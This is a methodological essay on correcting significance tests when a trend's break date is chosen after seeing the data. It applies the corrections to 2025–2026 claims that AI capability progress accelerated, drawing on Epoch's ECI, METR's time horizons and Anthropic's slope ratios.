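An analyst who follows a single indicator can still run many tests on it. Analysts usually notice a bend in the chart, put the break there, and then test whether the slopes on either side differ. The ordinary p-value for that test assumes that the date doesn't depend on the data. But the analyst picked the date because the slopes around it differed, so the test statistic is the largest from many possible break dates, and it is often large even when nothing has changed.

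The formula for independent tests, 1 − (1 − α)^m, doesn't apply directly, because two neighbouring break dates split the data almost identically and so give almost the same result. Particle physicists and econometricians both faced this problem decades ago, and their solutions are closely related.

### Local and global p-values

Physicists often search for a new particle by looking for a bump, an excess of collisions at a particular mass. They usually don't know the mass in advance, so they scan a wide range. When they find an excess, its local p-value is the probability of seeing one at least that large at that mass if there is no new particle. The global p-value is the probability, under the same assumption, of seeing one at least that large anywhere in the range. Physicists call the difference between the two the look-elsewhere effect, and the ratio of global to local the trial factor.

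The direct way to get a global p-value is to simulate the whole search many times with no particle present, but a probability of one in a million would take many millions of simulations. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a shortcut. Let q be the test statistic at each mass, which is roughly the squared number of standard deviations by which the data exceed the background. In pure noise, q wiggles up and down across the range. For q to exceed a high level c somewhere, it must either start above c or cross it on the way up. So

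global p ≤ local p + N(c),

where N(c) is the expected number of upward crossings of c. Crossings of a high level are too rare to count, but their number falls at a known rate, so physicists can count crossings of a low level c₀ in a few dozen simulations and scale down:

N(c) = N(c₀) · e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

Suppose noise crosses the level 1 four times on average, and the largest excess is 3.6 standard deviations, so c is about 13. The local p-value is 0.00016. The expected number of crossings of the level c is 4 × e^(−6), or about 0.01, so the global p-value is also about 0.01. Searching has made the p-value about 60 times larger.

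Physicists saw this happen in December 2015. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, both reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. The local significance at ATLAS was 3.6 standard deviations, but the global significance was 2.0, a p-value of about 0.02. At CMS the figures were 2.6 and 1.2. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the possible particle. By August 2016 both experiments had collected roughly four times as much new data, and the excess was gone.

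### Critical values for a searched break

Economists had a similar argument about dates. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proposed that many economic series follow a steady trend with a single break, at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973. Perron treated both dates as known. Christiano (1992) objected in *Searching for a Break in GNP* that economists had chosen such dates after looking at the data, so conventional p-values overstated the evidence. After allowing for the search, Christiano no longer found good evidence of a break in postwar US output. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock, and the Unit-Root Hypothesis*, modified Perron's test to estimate the date from the data. For a break in level halfway through the sample, Perron's test statistic had to fall below −3.76 to be significant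 at the 5% level. With the date estimated, it had to fall below −4.80, and several of Perron's results were no longer significant.

Andrews (1993) gave a general method in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The analyst computes the statistic for a break at every date in the middle 70% of the sample and keeps the largest. For a date fixed beforehand, a change in one quantity is significant at 5% if the statistic exceeds 3.84. For the largest statistic over all dates, the critical value is 8.68 (from the table Andrews corrected in 2003; the original had 8.85). An analyst who searches but still uses 3.84 will get a false alarm about 40% of the time in a long series.

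Andrews's table doesn't suit AI trends, for two reasons. First, it assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample, which calendar time doesn't because it only goes up. *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function of a Dynamic Time Series* (Vogelsang, 1997) provides separate tables for trending series. Second, analysts of AI progress often require the two line segments to meet at the break. Moving the break by a month then hardly changes the fit, so the statistic varies smoothly with the date and the search includes fewer distinct attempts. This makes Andrews's critical value too strict.

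Davies (1987) dealt with smooth searches of this kind in *Hypothesis Testing When a Nuisance Parameter Is Present Only Under the Alternative*, and Gross and Vitells took their crossing argument from there. For joined segments, evenly spaced points and independent noise, the Davies bound works out as

p ≤ P(χ²₁ > c) + 0.276 · L · e^(−c/2), with L = 2 · ln((1 − π)/π).

Here c is the largest statistic, P(χ²₁ > c) is the p-value it would have had at a date fixed in advance, and π is the share of the sample left out at each end.

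| Test | 5% critical value | Fixed-date p-value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Date fixed in advance | 3.84 | 0.05 |
| Joined segments, middle 70% searched | 6.4 | 0.011 |
| Joined segments, middle 80% searched | 6.8 | 0.009 |
| Change in level, middle 70% searched (Andrews) | 8.68 | 0.003 |

The trial factor for joined segments is 4 or 5, compared with about 140 for ATLAS, because a short trend can bend in only a few distinct places.

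Choosing a date because it marks a real event, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, avoids a search only if the analyst would have chosen that event whatever the chart looked like. Perron defended 1929 as a date set by a real event rather than by a search. If any of six events could have served, a Bonferroni correction puts the critical value at 7.0, slightly stricter than the value for searching every date in the middle 80%.

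### Recent breaks and correlated errors

Leaving out the last 15% of the sample is awkward here because people mostly want to know whether AI progress has sped up in the last few months. But Andrews showed that the critical value grows without limit as the excluded share shrinks to zero. Near the end of the sample, the later slope depends on two or three points, and it's easy to find a date from which so few points rise steeply.

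Andrews (2003) offered an alternative for this situation in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*. The analyst measures how far the latest stretch of data departs from the trend, does the same for every earlier stretch of equal length, and ranks the latest departure against the earlier ones. This works even if the latest stretch is a single point, but it can't produce strong evidence from a short history. With eight earlier models, for example, the newest has a one-in-nine chance of showing the largest departure even if the trend hasn't changed.

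Correlated errors cause a separate problem. If one score above the trend tends to follow another, a run of high scores looks like a new slope. Let r be the correlation between one error and the next. In a long series, the true standard error of the slope is about √((1 + r)/(1 − r)) times the one that ordinary software reports. At r = 0.5 that is 1.7 times. An F statistic depends on the square of the standard error, so a reported 6.4 should be about 2.1.

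Climate scientists are having the same dispute about whether global warming has recently sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature datasets from 1850 to 2023 for changes in slope, allowing for correlation between years. They found a change in the 1970s but no later change in most of the datasets, despite the record heat of 2023. They calculated that the rate of warming would have had to rise by at least 55% for them to detect a recent speed-up.

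Foster and Rahmstorf (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. They first subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun's output. This removes much of the noise and most of its persistence, and in the adjusted data warming since about 2015 is significantly faster than before. The two results are compatible, since reducing the noise can reveal a change that it had hidden, but the adjustment adds choices of its own. Rahmstorf and Foster were aware of the date problem. In *Global temperature evolution: recent trends and some pitfalls* (2017), they and Cahill had criticised earlier claims that warming had slowed, partly because the people making them had picked the start year after seeing the data.

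This problem is harder for AI progress. There is no independent record of disturbances to subtract, as there is for El Niño, and the errors are probably very persistent, because developers build each model on what they learned from the last and so rarely lose a lucky gain. In the extreme case, the frontier is a random walk with drift, in which every surprise shifts the level permanently. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995) showed in *Spurious Break* that fitting broken lines to such a series tends to produce a break where none exists. In *Testing for Shifts in Trend With an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, Perron and Yabu (2009) developed a test that is valid whether or not surprises are permanent, but it would have little power with 10 or 20 frontier models.

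### The slope ratios for Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it also introduced a test for acceleration. Anthropic computed the slope ratio of its frontier series on the AECI, with the break at each of the three preceding models in turn. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the results, in AECI points a year:

| Break at | Models after the break | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
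|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all three ratios when it could have chosen one. But it gave no p-value, and the 4.28 carries very little information. Only 61 days separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so each extra point in Mythos Preview's score adds about 6 points a year to the later slope. Anthropic later gave that score a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8, which makes the slope uncertain by about 40 points a year from one end of the interval to the other. The frontier series starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so the usual 15% exclusion would have ruled out any break after mid-December 2025. This would have removed the 4.28 and kept the other two ratios.

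Some of Anthropic's checks addressed these problems. It recalculated the ratio after removing groups of benchmarks and models, and described the result as relatively stable. However, it wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with such changes. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. This resembles the end-of-sample test. Anthropic didn't publish the individual results, and with eight earlier frontier models, even the largest departure on record would have a p-value of at least 0.11.

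According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, the fixed point of the ECI scale, and corrected this with its next release. The scaling error was harmless here because rescaling doesn't change a ratio of slopes.

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, came nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic put it 1.0 point above the line through the models up to Opus 4.6, which was within the error bars, whereas Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* took this as evidence that Mythos Preview had beaten the trend because it was larger. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratios, however. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 explained that the calculation uses only models that advance the frontier, which excluded both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. There is a case for this rule, because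 a smaller model's score is weak evidence of what the largest can do. But the rule makes the measure lopsided, since a model well above the old line raises the ratio and a later one that falls back to the line can't lower it.

Mythos 5 was a fairer test, since it did advance the frontier. It scored 161.3 against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That gain of 2.4 points in 63 days is about 14 points a year, close to the old pace. A slope of 28.8 points a year would have produced a gain of 5 points, and a slope of 67.4 nearly 12. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was on the old trend, shifted upwards by the Mythos Preview jump. The interval for Mythos 5 alone runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so the gain could have been 5 points, but 12 is hard to reconcile with these scores.

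By September, Anthropic had another frontier model, Mythos 5.1, which scored about 2.5 points above its re-estimated score for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the Mythos Preview jump as "a one-time event" that had moved the whole trend line up. Within five months, Anthropic had reinterpreted a slope ratio of up to 4.28 as a one-off jump.

### Two dates for the ECI

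Epoch AI searched for a break in the ECI using the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the models' dates and fitted two joined segments at each. The best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85.

To check whether the break was worth including, Epoch compared the two models on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of misfit that adds two points for every parameter, so lower is better. The straight line, with two parameters, scored 48.8, and the broken line, with four, scored 43.6. Without the penalties the scores are 44.8 and 35.6, and the difference, 9.2, is the test statistic for the break. For a date fixed in advance, this would give a p-value of 0.002. The Davies bound, which corrects for searching over the middle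 80% of the series, gives 0.015. Both figures are approximations for long series, and allowing for only 17 points raises the second to about 0.04. The ECI break is therefore still significant at the 5% level after the correction for searching, but only narrowly, and only if the errors are independent.

The AIC comparison looks stronger than this because AIC's two-point penalty for the break date is much too small to offset the advantage of searching for it. If the trend were straight with independent noise, a line with a searched break would still beat the straight line on AIC about a fifth of the time in a long series, and more often with 17 data points. Epoch also redrew its dataset at random 2,000 times, and the broken line won on AIC in 90% of cases. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few particular models, but not how often the search would find a break in a straight trend,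 because every redrawn dataset comes from data that already contain the bend. Epoch notes that it didn't compare the broken line with a smooth curve, which matters because a search for a single date would have returned one even if progress had been speeding up gradually all along.

Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

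In September 2026 Epoch AI described the same acceleration differently. It divided the record-setting models by type and fitted a separate line to each type, without requiring the lines to meet. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024, and other models by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The new date, September 2024, lies outside the earlier interval, which looks like a contradiction.

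Most of the difference between the two dates comes from whether the lines must join. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for the others at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The slopes, before rounding, are 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. If we extend the steeper line backwards, the gap closes by 7.8 points a year, so the lines meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A model with joined segments can't include a jump, so a jump in the data shifts the break to an earlier date. In such a model, a jump and a steeper slope in September would look like a change of slope alone in early 2024. Epoch's April date and its September date probably describe the same event.

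The size of the change is less certain than its date because, as with the ten records from autumn 2025, it depends heavily on GPT-4. Without GPT-4, scores across the remaining nine non-reasoning models rise by 10.8 points a year, and the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Epoch's first analysis depends less on GPT-4 because it included earlier models, although their scores have wide error bars.

### The spread of dates for METR's time horizon

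Published accounts of METR's series date the change differently. METR said in its original paper of March 2025 that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The doubling times of 196 days for the whole period and 131 days since 2023 imply a break at the start of 2023. Epoch, using the same method it used on the ECI, put the break in October 2024 and the speed-up at 40%.

Epoch published its data, so we can see how the evidence for a break changes with the date chosen. Fifteen models set a record time horizon, from GPT-2 at about two seconds to Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. The table shows the results of fitting joined line segments to the logarithm of the horizon. The statistic is the reduction in the sum of squared errors from adding the break, divided by the remaining error variance. If the date were fixed in advance, the statistic would need to exceed 4.75 to be statistically significant.

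| Break at start of | Doubling time before (days) | Doubling time after (days) | Slope ratio | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 203 | 174 | 1.16 | 1.2 |
| July 2023 | 203 | 169 | 1.20 | 2.2 |
| January 2024 | 203 | 160 | 1.27 | 4.5 |
| July 2024 | 202 | 147 | 1.37 | 8.5 |
| October 2024 | 200 | 140 | 1.43 | 10.3 |
| January 2025 | 198 | 132 | 1.50 | 9.2 |
| April 2025 | 195 | 123 | 1.59 | 6.1 |

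A break in October 2024 fits best, as Epoch also found, but dates from about February 2024 to May 2025 fit nearly as well by the usual standard. The slope ratio rises steadily as the break moves later, so an analyst who wants a dramatic figure can get one by choosing a late date within that range. A break at the start of 2023 has almost no support in this dataset.

The p-value for October 2024 is 0.007 if the date was fixed in advance and roughly 0.03 after the Davies correction for searching over dates. This result depends heavily on the last model, Opus 4.5. Without it, the largest statistic falls to about 5.8 and the corrected p-value rises to roughly 0.1.

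New data made the 750 GeV bump disappear, but here they have strengthened the case for a change. When Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the straight line would have reached about 3.7 hours and the broken line about 5.3. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval starting at 5.3. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its set of tasks in the meantime, but the result favours the broken line.

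### Searching indicators and dates together

An analyst who looks for a bend at any date in several indicators is searching over both dates and indicators. The simplest way to correct for both is to find a p-value for each indicator that allows for the search over dates, then apply Bonferroni, Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to those p-values. The critical values below are for Bonferroni, with joined segments and a search over the middle 70% of dates.

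| Indicators tested | Date fixed in advance | Date searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| 39 | 10.4 | 13.6 |

The ECI's statistic of 9.2 and the time horizon's 10.3 are each significant if the analyst searched only that indicator for a date of change, but neither would be if it were the best of ten indicators. Which case applies depends on how the analyst chose the indicator. One can reasonably argue that the ECI and the time horizon were the obvious series to examine, but that would be harder to argue for a single benchmark picked from the 39 in Epoch's index.

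The Bonferroni step is too strict when the indicators overlap, and simulation can avoid this. It follows the procedure that Westfall and Young set out in *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* (1993):

1. Fit a trend with no break to every indicator, and record how far each model lies from each trend.
2. Build an artificial history by adding randomly chosen deviations back to the unbroken trends. Move all of a model's deviations together, so that a model that was lucky on one benchmark stays lucky on the others.
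3. Search the artificial history exactly as the real one, over every indicator and every date, and keep the largest statistic.
4. Repeat this, say, 999 times. The global p-value is one plus the number of artificial histories that match or beat the real result, divided by 1,000.

If 24 artificial histories do at least as well as the real one, the global p-value is 0.025. Near-copies of an indicator add almost nothing to the largest statistic, so including them barely raises the p-value. The procedure also accounts for any other choice that the analyst can write into step 3, such as the share of dates excluded at the ends. Step 2 is the weak point, because shuffling models at random destroys any persistence in their deviations. If real leaps are permanent, the artificial histories will produce large statistics too rarely, and the p-value will be too small. Shuffling blocks of consecutive models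 preserves some of the persistence, but 15 or 20 models make only a few blocks.

Another approach is to assume that any acceleration began at the same time in every indicator, and to search for one shared date instead of a separate date for each. Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock (1998), in *Testing for and Dating Common Breaks in Multivariate Time Series*, showed that this can date a break much more precisely. Adding series that share the break narrows the interval around the estimated date. A longer history does little to narrow it for a break of a given size, because only data near the break help to date it. The gain from adding series is largest when each has its own noise, so it is limited for AI indicators, which share some of theirs.

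## Other choices that can create or hide an acceleration

Even an analyst who fixes the break date before seeing any data can influence the answer by choosing which models to include, when the series starts, which scale to use and whether the trend line may jump at the break date. Reasonable people make these choices differently, and the slope ratio sometimes depends more on them than on what AI developers did.

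### Why running only one analysis is not enough

A researcher who runs 20 tests and reports only the best one will mislead readers. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that a p-value can be just as misleading when an honest researcher runs a single test of a hypothesis stated in advance.

Their argument starts from the meaning of a p-value, which is a probability over all the datasets that could have turned up if there had been no effect. Call the data y and the analyst's choices φ. If the analyst settles φ beforehand, the test statistic is T(y; φ), and ordinary software gives the right p-value. If the analyst looks at the data and then does what seems sensible, the statistic is T(y; φ(y)), because different data would have led to different choices. The software's calculation then leaves out all the datasets in which the analyst would have run some other test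 and found a significant result.

Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who gives Democrats and Republicans the same mathematics problem, worded in terms of either health care or the military, and expects the wording to matter. If the difference shows up only among men, the researcher can explain why and run the test on men. Had it shown up only among women, or only in one party, the researcher could have explained that just as easily. The researcher ran only one test, but several patterns in the data would have counted as success.

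An analyst of AI progress might be willing to study either the leading developer's models or everyone's, and choose between them after seeing the charts. Suppose nothing has changed, the two possible tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the analyst always finds the chart with a bend more relevant, the chance of a false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, even though the analyst runs only one test. Five yes-or-no decisions allow 32 analyses. These overlap heavily, but if they varied as much as eight independent tests, the chance would be 34%.

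Honest analysts can differ this much. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees show more red cards to darker-skinned players. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

### The decisions in a study of AI trends

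A total across developers can accelerate even when no single developer does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total was bound to speed up as Anthropic's share rose. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold, their total goes from 11 to 45, 222.5 and 1,429. The total's annual growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.4-fold, although each company's growth rate stays constant.

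**Public or internal models, and which date to give them.** Developers hold stronger models than they have released. Including these gives a more current picture, but outsiders can't check the scores, and an unreleased model has no release date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access to the date each such model became available to most Anthropic employees. Mixing internal dates with public release dates can distort the slope. If two models five points apart are released four months apart, the slope is 15 points a year. Dating the second by its internal availability six weeks earlier, while leaving the first at its public release, raises the slope to 23.

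**Record-setters or every release.** A frontier series keeps only the best score so far, and the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate ability. The best score from four equally able models will be, on average, about one standard error above their true level, and the best from 16 will be about 1.8 above. A developer that starts producing four candidates instead of one will therefore raise its frontier a little with no gain in ability. Using every release avoids this but adds small, cheap models that nobody intended to advance the frontier.

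**The baseline.** A slope ratio can be high because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety threshold refers to twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. METR's baseline, the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, could differ from that fastest rate. If a developer had advanced at 12 points a year for ten months and then at 18 for ten more, a new pace of 29 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the faster rate.

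**The version of the data.** Index scores change whenever the producer refits the index. Epoch AI put OpenAI's o3-pro at 148.75 in the data for its first ECI analysis and at 147.51 in the data for its later one, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 both times. The two models came out 58 days apart, so this revision, though well inside the error bars, doubles the apparent pace between them from 8 points a year to 16.

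**The scale and the scoring model.** A change in either can create or hide an acceleration if it affects old and new models differently. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's series to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the line on a log scale without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, but checking this requires data METR hasn't released.

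A correction that mainly affects recent models changes the slope of the trend line. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it used regularization, a technique that restrains extreme estimates. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is 0.32 of a doubling. If it applied in full to the newest model and not at all to one released a year earlier, a doubling time of 131 days over that year would become 148 days. METR warned that its results were growing more sensitive to such choices as models exhausted its tasks.

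An analyst could also plot progress in units of difficulty for AI instead of doublings. Nguyen and Fithian derived these units from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

**The shape of the trend.** To test whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven trend shapes, ranging from a straight line to an exponential and including separate lines for reasoning models and other models. It constrained the four curved shapes to bend only upwards, which suits a study of whether progress sped up but means that those four could not have registered a slowdown. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable curves fit METR's horizons about equally well, agreeing about the past but disagreeing strongly about the future. A good fit is therefore weak grounds for preferring the curve that accelerates.

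### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Nearly all of these decisions affected the best-known measurement of 2026. In its November assessment, METR fitted a trend to AECI scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The later slope is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

Brinsa explains that the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover uncertainty about the choice of models or the rest of the method. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the ratios ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

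Such a technical assumption can have a large effect because test results alone don't show how far apart two models are. The index has to estimate that distance from how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Recent models improve on the hardest tasks, so an assumption that places those tasks further apart gives recent models bigger gains. To lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.1, a point near the top of the scale would have to represent 58% as much progress as a point lower down. To raise it to 2.9, a point near the top would have to represent 53% more progress than a point lower down. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which is right. Collecting more scores of the same kind would narrow the 95% interval but might do little about this problem.

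Adding unreleased models changed the figure less. Mowshowitz compares METR's 1.9 with an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and attributes the difference to the newer internal models. Those models had more effect on METR's interpretation, making a lasting change seem more plausible than a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

The choice of developers mattered more. With models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, which fits a caution METR attached to its main estimate. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR said Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth could have raised the estimate, as could overfitting, where a developer's models become better at the benchmarks than at the work the benchmarks represent. If slow earlier growth is the reason, part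 of the 1.9 reflects Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

The 1.4 doesn't contradict the 1.9, however, because they measure different things. Anthropic's threshold concerns its own progress, so the 1.9, which comes from the Anthropic series, is the relevant figure there. The 1.4 is more relevant to whether the whole field has sped up. News reports that gave METR's figure, the 1.9, as the speed of "AI" applied a figure for Anthropic to the whole field.

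METR's overall judgment, that progress had roughly doubled, also drew on evidence readers can't see. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. This makes forking paths harder to rule out, because readers can see some of the forks in the AECI analysis but none in the rest of the evidence.

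### How critics redrew the chart

Within days, people outside METR were redrawing its AECI chart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to make several versions, out of concern that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly. One had no trend lines, and others showed only public models, only Opus models, or only Anthropic's largest model family at each date.

dprkay expected a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by moderately faster progress as Anthropic's staff began using it. A version with both, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, fitted quite well with a later slope of 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview before the slope changed gave 1.69. In both versions the jump accounts for part of the rise, and the slope ratio comes out below METR's 1.9.

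Some versions lowered the estimate, but when dprkay excluded the Mythos models and relied mainly on Opus, the recent slope rose to 34.8 points a year, more than twice METR's earlier rate. If the Opus line stayed that steep, it would soon overtake the Mythos line, which rises 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suggests that the smaller models were catching up because Anthropic was training them on output from Mythos, but adds that this is only a partial explanation because Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line.

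dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points apart from them, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. They are probably different versions of the same underlying model. If so, the recent trend rests on fewer independent data points than the chart suggests, and its interval should be somewhat wider.

These re-cuts differ less from METR's reading than they seem to. dprkay accepts that the internal models rule out a jump with no change of slope, and guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached double. They still disagree about how much of the rise came from a jump. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is evidence against the simplest explanation of a jump, that Anthropic suddenly trained a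 much larger model. dprkay still finds it hard not to assume such a jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. Both could be right if Mythos Preview was on the old compute trend and the Opus models released after it were well below it, but only someone with the redacted compute figures could check this.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of running comments begun in 2024), divided the public ECI by developer instead. In this breakdown, the frontier's roughly twofold speed-up when reasoning models arrived in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024, but their slope also roughly doubled, suddenly, in late 2025, with a fairly straight line on either side. Each company sped up once, so the frontier did not speed up twice and is not moving at four times its original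 pace.

Nobody attributed the first break to AI-assisted research, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should explain the second that way. Perhaps large-scale training of reasoning models produced both, and Anthropic reached that scale a year after OpenAI.

Epoch AI's published records support the claim about the frontier. Epoch lists six record-setting models from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and their scores rise by about 17 points a year. In the autumn 2025 snapshot, the scores of the five from o1-mini to GPT-5 rose by 13.8 points a year. The later rate is about 1.3 times the earlier one, though the two come from different versions of the index. A second doubling would have meant nearly 28 points a year.

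The late-arrival explanation is less secure. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's break date, so the explanation requires a delay between adopting the method and using it at full scale, which is possible. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it disagrees with nostalgebraist mainly about what sustained the pace afterwards. Splitting the data by company also leaves each series sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and choosing a separate break date for each company adds to the search over dates.

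If Anthropic had a single late speed-up, its line should stay roughly straight from here, but if AI is increasingly speeding up the work of building AI, the line should steepen again.

### Running every reasonable analysis

An analyst can run all the reasonable re-cuts instead of arguing over them one at a time. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel (2016) called this a multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The analyst lists the reasonable options at each decision, runs every combination that makes sense and reports all the results. The paper used as its example two studies claiming that women's religious and political attitudes vary with the menstrual cycle. Reasonable ways of preparing the data produced 120 versions of the first study and 210 of the second, and whether the effects were significant often depended on the version.

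Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a related method in *Specification Curve Analysis*. A specification is one complete set of choices. The analyst sorts the estimates from smallest to largest, plots them as a curve and marks below each estimate the choices that produced it. They found that a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people was not robust across 1,728 specifications. A finding that employers discriminate against applicants with distinctively Black names was robust.

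The ten ECI records from GPT-4 to GPT-5 provide a small example. With the break fixed at the arrival of o1-mini in September 2024, three decisions can still vary. GPT-4 can be included with its March 2023 score, included with its June 2023 score and date, or left out. The lines fitted before and after the break can be separate, which allows a jump, or joined at the break. The series can end with GPT-5 or with the record before it, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, these choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications.

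| Slope ratio | GPT-4 | Lines | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | left out | joined | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0.8 | left out | joined | GPT-5 |
| 1.2 | left out | separate | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1.3 | left out | separate | GPT-5 |
| 1.6 | June | joined | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1.6 | June | joined | GPT-5 |
| 1.8 | June | separate | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 1.9 | June | separate | GPT-5 |
| 3.2 | March | joined | GPT-5 |
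| 3.3 | March | joined | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 4.8 | March | separate | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 5.3 | March | separate | GPT-5 |

The table's columns show that the treatment of GPT-4 matters most, because it sorts the rows perfectly into three blocks. Joining the lines matters less, and the last model hardly matters. An analyst with time for one more check should re-examine GPT-4's score.

The two ratios below 1, which would mean that progress slowed, come from poor specifications. Joined lines can't represent the jump that came with o1-mini. Without GPT-4, the early series is so short that its best-fit line has to rise very steeply, about 19 points a year, to reach the new level in time. The later slope of 15 then looks like a slowdown. A careful analyst would probably drop these two specifications after seeing why they fail. But choosing what to drop after seeing the results is itself a forking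 path, so the analyst should show the table with and without them.

Ten of the 12 ratios (83%) are above 1. This share is not the probability that progress accelerated, because it depends on which options the analyst included. It falls to six out of eight (75%) without the June option and rises to 100% with separate lines only. An analyst could push it up or down by adding more variations of an option that favours one side. The 12 results also come from the same ten models. If o1-mini's score was too high by luck, all 12 are affected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 separate studies.

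Simonsohn and colleagues therefore test the curve as a whole. A version of their test for trends generates artificial histories with no break, as in the search over dates, and runs all 12 specifications on each. The real history's median ratio is about 1.7, and the p-value depends on how often an artificial history's median ratio equals or exceeds it. This accounts for the overlap between specifications, but it can't show whether the list of specifications was sensible.

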